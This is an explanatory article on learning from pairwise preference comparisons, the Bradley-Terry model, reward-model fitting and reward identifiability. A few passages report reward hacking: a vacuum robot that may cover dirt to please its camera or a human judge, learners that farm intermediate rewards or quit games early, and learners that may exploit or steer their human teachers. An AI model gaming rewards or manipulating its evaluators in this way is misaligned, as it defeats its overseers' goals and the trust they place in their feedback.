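# Learning from pairwise preference comparisons instead of rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model

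## Why would a learner be given comparisons instead of rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, makes a series of decisions. After each action, it observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, for how good the action was. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning also involves a series of decisions, but replaces the reward with comparisons, in which a person says which of two options is better. Researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these comparisons into something the learner can maximise. This statistical model relates the probability of each answer to the difference between the two options' unobserved rewards.

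### Decisions in sequence

Suppose a delivery robot is at its depot with a parcel. It can take route A, take route B, or wait (W). These choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 to its operators. The robot never receives those numbers, and the operators may never have written them down.

Whatever matters about the robot's situation when it decides, such as its position and its battery charge, makes up the *state*. A, B and W are the *actions*. An action $a$ in a state $s$ earns the reward $r(s,a)$, and it also affects which state comes next: each possible next state $s'$ has a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depends on the present state and the action, and on nothing earlier. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities,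 the reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, which for $H$ steps is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h),$$

or the plain sum if $\gamma = 1$. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The learner's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

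This is harder than picking the action with the largest reward because each action also affects the next state. Suppose route A is steep and drains the battery, so the robot can only wait at its next decision. Route B leaves enough charge for any of the three actions. If the robot starts with A, its return over two decisions is 2 + 0 = 2. If it starts with B, it can then take A, for a return of 1 + 2 = 3. B is therefore the better first choice, even though A has the higher reward. If route A were flat and didn't drain the battery, the robot would do best to take it both times.

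### Why the number is often missing

Some rewards are easy to write down. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) contrasts such cases with robot soccer, where a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. It also cites a study of medical treatment whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. With that number, a policy can make up for a death by earning more than 60 points elsewhere, whether or not anybody intended that tradeoff. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same problem. If the aim is to avoid a death no matter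 what, the reward should be minus infinity, but classic algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to pick a finite number.

Even a designer who can assign numerical rewards may choose ones that encourage the wrong behavior. Wirth and colleagues describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera no longer detects any dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up. Kaufmann and colleagues collect similar cases from simulations and games, in which learners accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal or left a game early to escape negative rewards. Designers usually add intermediate rewards for partial progress because success at the full task can be so rare that the learner has almost nothing to learn from. But each added reward is another that the learner can pursue without completing the task.

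The operators of the delivery robot may also have conflicting goals, such as speed, a long battery life and pavements clear for pedestrians. To combine these in a single reward, they have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid frightening one pedestrian, and they may have no such rate in mind until they see two actual journeys.

Some tasks have no measurement that could serve as a reward. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No program can look up which poem is better, but a reader can still pick one. When a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers now train language models on the result of the check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, human preferences are now used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

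A comparison requires much less of a person than a reward function does. The operator only has to say that route A is better than route B, without knowing that A is worth 2 or what the units are. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) study a version of the problem in which the feedback for each pair of trajectories is a single bit, 0 or 1. Only experiments can settle whether people answer such questions more reliably than they give scores.

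A person could also demonstrate the task and let the learner infer the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks: someone must be able to perform the task well, the learner struggles to surpass its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Someone who drives fast may still want a self-driving car to be cautious. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, where judging two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

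A comparison gives the learner only a single bit, so "A over B" is the same answer whether B is slightly worse or a disaster. Comparisons also don't eliminate reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether a learner trained this way will exploit errors in human judgement, or influence its teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. The vacuum cleaner that hides dirt from its camera could also hide it from a person comparing two of its cleaning runs.

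Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, go further and argue that comparisons can express certain goals that scalar rewards cannot. For example, if someone prefers A to B, B to W and W to A, no assignment of numbers to the three options can reproduce those preferences. But this advantage disappears under the Bradley-Terry model, because the model starts by assigning every option a number. Using it therefore assumes that a reward exists and only needs to be found.

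### What a person can compare

"Which is better?" needs two things to choose between, and the choice of those things changes both the person's work and the learner's.

The most direct question asks which of two actions is better in a given state, such as whether the robot should choose A or B at the depot with a certain charge. As the steep route showed, this question is ambiguous, because A can have the higher immediate reward while B has the higher return. Wirth and colleagues point out that answers about immediate merit are hard to use, since each applies only to its own state and gives no way to weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another. Answers about the long run are much easier to use, because the learner only has to pick the preferred action in every state. But this shifts the difficulty to the person, who must predict how things will turn out, assuming the robot acts well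 afterwards. Fürnkranz and colleagues made this easier by fixing a policy for the later steps, so that the person can look at sample outcomes of each action instead of imagining the best possible continuation.

A person can also compare state-action pairs from different states, such as taking route A with a full battery and waiting at a customer's door with an empty one. The preference may then reflect the action, the state or both. Chess annotators rate moves and positions separately, marking moves from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move and using other symbols for positions. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the two kinds of mark are not interchangeable. An excellent move may be the only one that saves a player from losing and still leave a poor position, while a player who misses a checkmate has made a bad move but may still have a good position.

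Whole trajectories are the most common choice. Wirth and colleagues consider them the least demanding for the person, who can watch two complete journeys and say which went better, but they leave more work for the learner. Suppose the operator prefers "B, then A" to "A, then W". The answer doesn't show which of the two decisions led to the preference, a problem called temporal credit assignment. The problem is harder when the journeys begin in different places, because the preference may then reflect the starting point, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could handle this. Many systems compromise by showing short segments. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for small units, using video games as its example. A single frame can be easier to judge than a full recording, and the answers give the learner a richer signal.

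Formally, trajectories cover the other cases too, since an action in a state is a one-step trajectory. This equivalence is useful in proofs, but it doesn't show how hard the question is to answer.

The fourth kind of comparison is between two language model responses to the same prompt, the text that a user sends. The prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. In the standard set-up, the next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the response, so the problem is one step long and the return is just the reward. In a long conversation, however, each response does affect what the user writes next. Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered with only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change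 and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second response. This one comparison doesn't show whether they preferred it for the name or for the advice, and a learner that wrongly credits the advice may add such advice to everything.

Asking for a comparison can also change the state. When a shopping site shows a user two products and records the click, it obtains a comparison but also influences what the user will look at next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study this case. In their model, the learner picks a pair of options in every state it visits and sees only which one won, and its choice of pair can influence where it goes next. The preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes. They proved that, over a long run, the loss that no algorithm can avoid is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}$ than it would be if the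 pair didn't affect the next state, where $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode. The loss is larger because, in the worst case they construct, the most informative comparisons also lead to bad states. The delivery robot avoids this problem if its operator compares routes on a screen, but not if it has to drive both.

### A short history

The statistics are much older than the learning algorithms. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a law for comparative judgements in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, and applied it beyond physical stimuli to the excellence of specimens on an educational scale and to opinions on disputed public issues. In 1928–29 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a method for estimating the strength of chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls that paper far ahead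 of its time and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years or so. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at Zermelo's model in 1952, and it was named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to judge differences by the logarithms of the estimated strengths, which lie on a linear scale. In the modern use of the model, those logarithms are the rewards. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that some writers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model because of R. Duncan Luce's work on choice in 1959. The dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins, dates from 2009. In 2011 two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which deals with sequences of decisions. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained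 learners on Atari games from human choices between pairs of trajectory segments. Work on language models began in 2019 and reached the public in ChatGPT, whose announcement credited reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, that term at first meant the same thing as learning from relative feedback and later widened to include ratings, corrections and other human responses.

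### Three questions about the robot

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot is willing to answer, but the robot doesn't have the numbers 2, 1 and 0. Can it infer only the order of those numbers from her answers, or also the gaps between them or the values themselves? What does it measure each route against, if a comparison of A with B doesn't include waiting? And how many answers does it need before it can choose well?

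## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about the person who compares?

To learn from its operator's answers, the robot needs an assumption about how she chooses. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that she sometimes picks the option with the lower reward, and that she does so less often as the gap between the two rewards grows. The robot can therefore estimate the size of a gap from how often she picks the lower-reward option. If she always picked the option with the higher reward, the robot could learn the order of the three options but not the size of the gaps between them.

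### The formula in two forms

The older form gives each option $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$. When someone compares $i$ with $j$, the probability that $i$ wins is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Work on machine learning mostly uses a form written in rewards. Let the reward be the logarithm of the strength, $r_i = \log \pi_i$, so that $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

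$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_i - r_j = \log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the odds that $i$ wins, so a reward difference is the logarithm of some odds. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72. With the robot's rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and W, the model predicts these answers:

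| Comparison | Reward difference | Odds | First option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| B against W | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| A against W | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |

Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same table, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Elo ratings in chess use a version of this scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so one unit of reward is about 174 Elo points.

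### Luce's axiom

Many other curves rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so the logistic one needs a justification. Luce supplied one in 1959 with an axiom about choosing from menus. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability that a person picks $i$ from a full menu $T$. If the menu shrinks to a smaller set $S$, the axiom requires

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Removing options rescales the remaining probabilities but keeps their ratios the same. Suppose the operator, offered all three options, picks A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and W (waiting) 9%. If waiting becomes impossible, she must pick A with probability 66.5/(66.5 + 24.5), or about 73%.

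The Bradley-Terry formula follows from the axiom. Let each option's strength be $\pi_i = \kappa\, p_T(i)$, where $\kappa$ is any positive constant, and let $S$ contain only $i$ and $j$. The constant cancels, and the axiom gives the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ as $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$.

The axiom has a well-known weakness, usually called the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and the red bus half the time, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If the commuter is indifferent between the blue bus and each of the other two options, the axiom predicts that they will take each vehicle a third of the time. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would presumably still drive half the time.

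For pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model requires less than Luce's full axiom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* traces a weaker condition, that odds multiply along a chain, to I. J. Good in 1955. If A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B beats W at the same odds, then A must beat W at 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 to 1. This condition is enough to produce the model. If W has a reward of 0 and every other option's reward is the log of its odds against W, then the multiplication rule makes the log-odds of A against B equal to A's reward minus B's, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The commuter could therefore break Luce's axiom on a menu of three and still compare pairs exactly as the model predicts.

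### Hidden utilities

A second derivation starts from what might happen in the operator's head. Each time she considers an option, she forms a momentary impression of it, $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$. The first part is the option's reward and the second is random noise. She then picks the option with the larger impression. To get the Bradley-Terry model, the noise terms must be independent, and it suffices that each follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

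$$P(\varepsilon_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(U_i \le x) = \exp(-\pi_i e^{-x}).$$

Option $i$ wins if its impression lands at some value $x$ and the other impression lands below $x$. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all values of $x$, gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \pi_i e^{-x} e^{-\pi_i e^{-x}} \cdot e^{-\pi_j e^{-x}}\, dx = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (\pi_i + \pi_j)\, e^{-x} e^{-(\pi_i + \pi_j) e^{-x}}\, dx.$$

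The last integral covers the whole density of another Gumbel variable, so it equals 1, and the ratio form remains.

Thurstone had used the same picture in 1927 with normal noise, the symmetric bell curve. If each noise term has standard deviation $s$, his model predicts

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard normal curve up to a point. *The many routes* relates the two kinds of noise to two ways of forming an impression from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise tends to the normal curve. If it is the strongest single stimulus, the noise tends, for many common distributions of the stimuli, to the Gumbel.

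For most purposes, the choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry hardly matters. If Thurstone's $s$ is set so that an option with a lead of one unit wins 73% of comparisons, as in the Bradley-Terry model, then an option with a lead of two wins 89% instead of 88%. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with W. Bradley (1982) also reports in *Paired Comparisons* that the two models give very similar results in applications, and prefers his own because it has more extensions. The models differ more when one option is far ahead. At a lead of five units, the weaker option wins about one comparison in 150 under Bradley-Terry and one in 1,000 under Thurstone, so a single upset is much stronger evidence against Thurstone's model.

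Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional and suggested trying others. Yellott (1977) quotes him on this in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* and proves that several noise distributions besides the Gumbel produce exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs. The Gumbel becomes the only possibility once people also choose from sets of three. Pairwise comparisons can therefore support the formula without supporting any particular account of how the operator judges.

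Yellott also found a simple condition that implies Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then chooses again from five identical servings of each. If multiplying every drink in this way never changes the chance of choosing coffee, the noise in the hidden utilities must be Gumbel.

### What the assumptions demand of the operator

Both derivations give every option a position on a single scale. The operator may care about speed, battery charge and pedestrians, but the model assumes she weighs them the same way each time. When several people answer, it assumes they share the same scale. Bradley retells an example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each taster judged each diet in ten comparisons. The tasters disagreed about the first diet, which won one comparison with the first taster and seven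 with the second. But their combined results, 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20 for the three diets, look like those of two people with no strong preferences.

The model assumes that the noise in the operator's choices depends only on the difference in reward. If one option's reward is one unit higher, she must choose it 73% of the time, whether she is comparing two similar streets or a main road with a canal path, and whether both options are excellent or both are awful. The order in which she sees them can't matter either. The basic model also requires her to pick one, although statisticians have developed versions that allow ties.

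The model fixes the logistic link function and its steepness in advance. If the operator became more careful, upsets would become rarer and the inferred reward gaps would grow, even though she valued the routes as before. The robot's rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are therefore measured relative to the noise in her answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the exact link is unnecessary when the goal is to pick the best of several language model responses, because any increasing transformation of the reward keeps them in the same order. But the robot adds rewards over several decisions, so a distorted scale can change which total is larger.

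The model also assumes that answers are independent of one another, like tosses of a biased coin. If an operator remembers her first verdict on A and B and repeats it 99 times, she has given only one independent answer, and a robot that counts it as 100 will be far too confident. Fang and colleagues point out a related assumption, that the selection of pairs to compare does not depend on the options' rewards.

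The practical meaning of independence depends on where the noise comes from. In the usual interpretation for language models, which Sun and colleagues spell out, the randomness comes from the choice of annotator. Each annotator has a fixed personal bias and would always give the same answer, so repeating a question to the same annotator would add nothing. A probability of 73% then means that 73 in 100 annotators prefer A, and the reward describes a population. The other interpretation uses the same formula, but the noise comes from one person whose impressions fluctuate, and the reward describes that person. This suits the robot's single operator, and asking her the same question again can be informative.

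*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions and adds that they often don't hold in practice. They are still useful because they are so restrictive. Ten options form 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own probability without a model, whereas Bradley-Terry determines all 45 probabilities from nine reward differences.

### Fitting the scores

The robot sees answers and has to work backwards to the rewards. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Because the answers are independent, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

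$$L(r) = -\sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

An answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner leads by one unit, and 1.31 if the winner trails by one. Scores that make many of the answers unlikely therefore give a higher total loss.

To reduce the loss, the robot needs to know which way to move each score. The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, so every win pulls an option's score up by the probability the model had given to a loss, and every loss pulls it down by the probability of a win. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, these pulls add up to

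$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_j c_{ij} - \sum_j n_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

which is the option's observed wins minus its predicted wins. At the best fit the two are equal for every option.

Suppose the operator makes 100 comparisons of each pair. A beats B 73 times, B beats W 73 times, and A beats W 88 times, so A has 161 wins in total, B has 100 and W has 39. The robot starts with all scores at 0, which predicts 100 wins for each option. A has 61 more wins than predicted, B has as many as predicted, and W has 61 fewer. The robot moves each score by a hundredth of this difference, to 0.61, 0 and −0.61. The new scores predict 142 wins for A, which is 19 too few, so A's score must rise further. Repeating the step gives gaps of 0.995 between A and B, 0.995 between B and W, and 1.99 between A and W, very close to the true gaps of 1, 1 and 2.

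The estimated difference between A and W also depends on how each compares with B. The 100 comparisons between A and W alone would give a difference of log(88/12) = 1.992, and the comparisons with B would give 2 × log(73/27) = 1.989. The fitted difference lies between the two. The model can also use indirect comparisons to predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. In a taste test that Bradley analyses, people made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, but never compared the third with the fourth. From their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143, the model predicts that the third would win about 62% of the time.

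The loss is convex in the scores, so the robot's downhill search can't get stuck at a wrong answer, wherever it starts. The curve $-\log \sigma(z)$ bends upwards everywhere, each $z$ is one score minus another, and a sum of such curves bends upwards too. The loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every score.

The model can have a unique best fit and still fit the data badly. If A beat W only 60 times in 100, the fitted gaps would shrink to 0.46, 0.46 and 0.93, and the model would predict 61, 61 and 72 wins where the operator gave 73, 73 and 60. Each option's total wins would match exactly, but each pair would be off by about 12. Statisticians therefore test the fit pair by pair instead of checking only the totals. In the taste test, the discrepancy was 2.02 on a measure that would average 2 if the model were true. Bradley reports that the model usually fits well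 in food and consumer testing, and that when it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack. But variants of one food are a fairly easy test, because they differ in far fewer ways than journeys or written answers do.

### When an option never loses

Suppose A wins all 200 of its comparisons. The model never gives a probability of exactly 1, so it predicts fewer than 200 wins for any finite score. Fitting therefore keeps raising A's score, and the loss keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

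The same thing can happen to a group of options. Bradley alters the taste test so that the second and third variants beat the first and fourth every time. The gap between the two groups then becomes infinite, though the gaps within each group stay finite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist, and are unique once one score or the average is fixed, exactly when the wins are *strongly connected*, meaning that however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. Comparisons that link all the options are not enough if one group wins every comparison with the other.

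The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores to the loss. Ridge regularisation adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This guarantees a finite solution whatever the answers were. Fang and colleagues note that in Bayesian terms the penalty acts as a prior belief that extreme scores are unlikely.

However, the finite number depends heavily on the penalty. If A beats W in 100 comparisons out of 100, ridge regularisation puts the gap at 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 10, at 3.9 when $\lambda$ is 1, and at 5.8 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The answers show that the gap is large, but the choice of $\lambda$ determines how large the estimate is. This is a problem for a robot that has to trade this gap against others, because the trade-offs it makes can depend on that choice.

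### From a table of scores to a reward model

So far each option has had its own score in a table. That works for Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from competing language models and the options are the models themselves. Sun and colleagues report 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average. In training data for a language model, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so 100,000 responses yield 50,000 comparisons. If each response had its own score in a table, no pair would be connected to any other, and the winners' scores would all grow without limit because no winner ever lost.

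A reward model avoids this by computing the score from a description of the option. Suppose the robot describes each journey by its length in minutes and the number of pedestrians it passes, and gives it the score

$$r = w_1 \times \text{minutes} + w_2 \times \text{pedestrians}.$$

The operator can now compare hundreds of different journeys, each only once, because all her answers help estimate the same two weights. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two journeys' descriptions. The model can then predict her preferences for journeys she has never compared. If the weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per pedestrian, a new journey that takes five minutes longer than another but passes four fewer pedestrians scores −1 + 2 = 1 unit higher, and the model predicts that she will prefer it 73% of the time.

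For text, nobody writes the description by hand. Developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add a small one, the scalar head, that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and condenses them into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the model LLaMA 7B. The head takes a weighted sum of these as the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable values in the network. Training minimises the same loss as before, averaged over the data:

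$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. For each comparison, training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and pushes harder if the model had expected the opposite answer.

The network lacks two of the table's advantages. First, the loss is still convex in the scores, but the scores now depend on $\theta$ in a complicated way, so training may stop short of the best fit. Second, a large enough network can learn to score every chosen response above the rejected one, and training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps indefinitely, just as with an undefeated option. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, which also leaves less time for the gaps to widen.

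Sun and colleagues proved that such a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their theorem requires training to end near the best fit and the reward to vary smoothly with the description, so that options with similar descriptions have similar rewards. This smoothness is a further assumption, beyond those about the person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model's extrapolation beyond the labelled data as "learned rather than observed". If a new journey includes a flight of steps, the robot's formula will still score it by minutes and pedestrians, and the score will look as definite as any other.

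## Which reward differences can comparisons identify?

A reward difference is *identifiable* if the exact probabilities of the operator's answers determine it. Which differences are identifiable depends on which pairs she compares. Repeating the same comparisons reduces sampling error, but it can't reveal a difference that isn't identifiable. Whether that difference matters depends on what the robot has to decide.

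### One free constant for each connected part

Adding the same number $c$ to every reward changes no answer, because the constant cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r_i + c) - (r_j + c)\big) = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

More can stay unknown if the operator compares only some of the pairs. The *comparison graph* has a point for each option and a line between any two options that she compared. It is connected if a path of lines joins every pair of options.

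*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. In the graph of these comparisons, no edge connects the first pair of fruits to the second. We can therefore add $c$ to the rewards of apples and oranges, and a different number $d$ to those of bananas and grapes, without changing the probability of either choice. This means the two choices can't tell us whether the person prefers apples to bananas or the reverse.

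Within a connected part, nothing else is free. Take two options $i$ and $j$ in the same part and a path between them, $i = k_0, k_1, \dots, k_m = j$. The probability on each line gives one reward difference, and the intermediate rewards cancel in the sum:

$$r_i - r_j = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} \big(r_{k_t} - r_{k_{t+1}}\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} \log \frac{P(k_t \succ k_{t+1})}{1 - P(k_t \succ k_{t+1})}.$$

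Comparisons identify every reward difference within a connected part of the comparison graph, including differences between options that nobody compared directly. Two sets of rewards that produce the same preference probabilities for these comparisons can differ only by a constant in each part, so a graph with three parts has three free constants.

Statisticians usually remove the constant with a convention. Fang and colleagues describe the two common ones, which set either the average reward or the reward of one chosen option to zero. Either convention leaves a single solution on a connected graph, but fixes only one of the two constants on a graph with two parts. Connectivity depends only on which questions were asked, while Ford's condition for finite scores also depends on the operator's answers so far. It requires that, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at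 least one win over the other. If the rewards are finite and the graph is connected, Ford's condition will be met too with enough answers, because every upset has some chance of happening under the model.

The preference data for language models nearly always form a graph with many disconnected parts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison. A reward model still scores all responses on what looks like a common scale. But if it gives a poem 4 and a recipe 2, the difference comes from the network's structure and training, because nobody compared the two.

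### The same result as a linear system

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the model as a set of linear equations. Let $\ell$ be the list of log-odds, one for each compared pair, and $r$ the list of rewards. Then $\ell = Br$, where each row of the matrix $B$ has a 1 for one option in the pair, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. For the robot's three options at the depot, this is

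$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_A \\ r_B \\ r_W \end{pmatrix}.$$

The *null space* of $B$ is the set of lists $v$ with $Bv = 0$. Adding such a list to the rewards leaves every log-odds unchanged, so the null space is exactly what the comparisons can't identify. Here it contains only the multiples of (1, 1, 1). In general, it contains the lists that are constant on each connected part of the graph. With $n$ options in $k$ parts, the system determines $n - k$ independent differences, so $n - k$ well-chosen questions are enough to find them.

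The robot needs only two of its three rows, but it can use the third to test the model. Xing proves that, on a connected graph, rewards matching all the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop. Going from A to B, from B to W and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If A beat W in only 60% of comparisons, the sum would be about 1.6, and no set of rewards could reproduce the three probabilities. Extra comparisons inside a connected part can therefore show that the model doesn't fit, but they can't determine the constant.

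The system also covers journeys if each row contains the number of times each action occurs in one journey minus the number of times it occurs in the other. If rewards depended only on the action, comparing "B, then A" with "A, then W" would give the same row as comparing B with W, because A occurs once in both journeys and cancels. The operator would have to compare longer sequences without providing any more information.

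### When the constant changes the best decision

The free constant does not affect a one-off choice. If A has a higher reward than B, it still does after both rise by 5. For the same reason, a separate free constant for each prompt does not matter when a language model only chooses among responses to a given prompt.

Now let the robot make two decisions. It first turns left or right, and neither turn earns anything. Turning left leads to state L and turning right to state R. In both states it can take route A, take route B or wait, with these rewards:

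| State | Route A | Route B | Wait | How often A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| R | 3 | 2 | 0 | 73% |

The best action beats waiting by 1 in L and by 3 in R, so the robot should turn right. But suppose the operator compares A with B in each state and never includes waiting. She gives the same answers in both places, and the system for the four rewards is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r_{L,A} \\ r_{L,B} \\ r_{R,A} \\ r_{R,B} \end{pmatrix}.$$

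The graph has two parts, and the null space contains both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The true rewards are 1 and 0 in L and 3 and 2 in R, but rewards of 6 and 5 in L and 3 and 2 in R also fit the answers. A robot that used the second set would turn left and earn 1 instead of 3. The comparisons identify the better route in each state but give no basis for choosing between the states.

As long as the robot chooses only between routes A and B, the harm comes entirely from the difference between the two constants, because adding the same number to all four rewards would raise the total for every journey that ends in A or B by that number. The operator could reveal the difference by comparing A with waiting, which she would prefer 73% of the time in L and 95% in R, provided that waiting is worth the same in both states. She could also compare A in L directly with A in R.

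The separate constants cause a problem only because she judges immediate rewards. If she judged each action by everything that follows from it, she would already prefer turning right at the first decision.

Even adding the same constant to every state's reward can change the best policy if episodes vary in length. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the customer's door, when the episode ends. A direct journey of 5 steps has a return of −5, and a detour of 20 steps has a return of −20. If the robot instead infers a reward of +1 per step, the returns become 5 and 20, and it does best to stay away from the door for as long as it can. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses this change of sign to show why a constant shift matters when journeys from the same state can have different lengths.

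Comparisons of equal-length segments can't detect a constant added to every step's reward. Raising each step's reward by 2, for example, adds 20 to the total of every ten-step segment, so the differences between segments stay the same. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths in their data, as is usual when people compare clips. Comparing complete deliveries of different lengths would reveal the shift. At −1 per step, a five-step delivery beats a six-step one 73% of the time, while at +1 per step it would win only 27% of the time. In the linear system, the entries in the row for two deliveries of different lengths don't sum to zero, so a constant shift is not in the null space.

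Knox and colleagues list two more cases in which comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a suitable reward function. If each segment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, because the segments include no later reward. If the answers contain no errors, they show only which segment has the higher summed reward, not by how much.

### Comparing whole journeys from the same start

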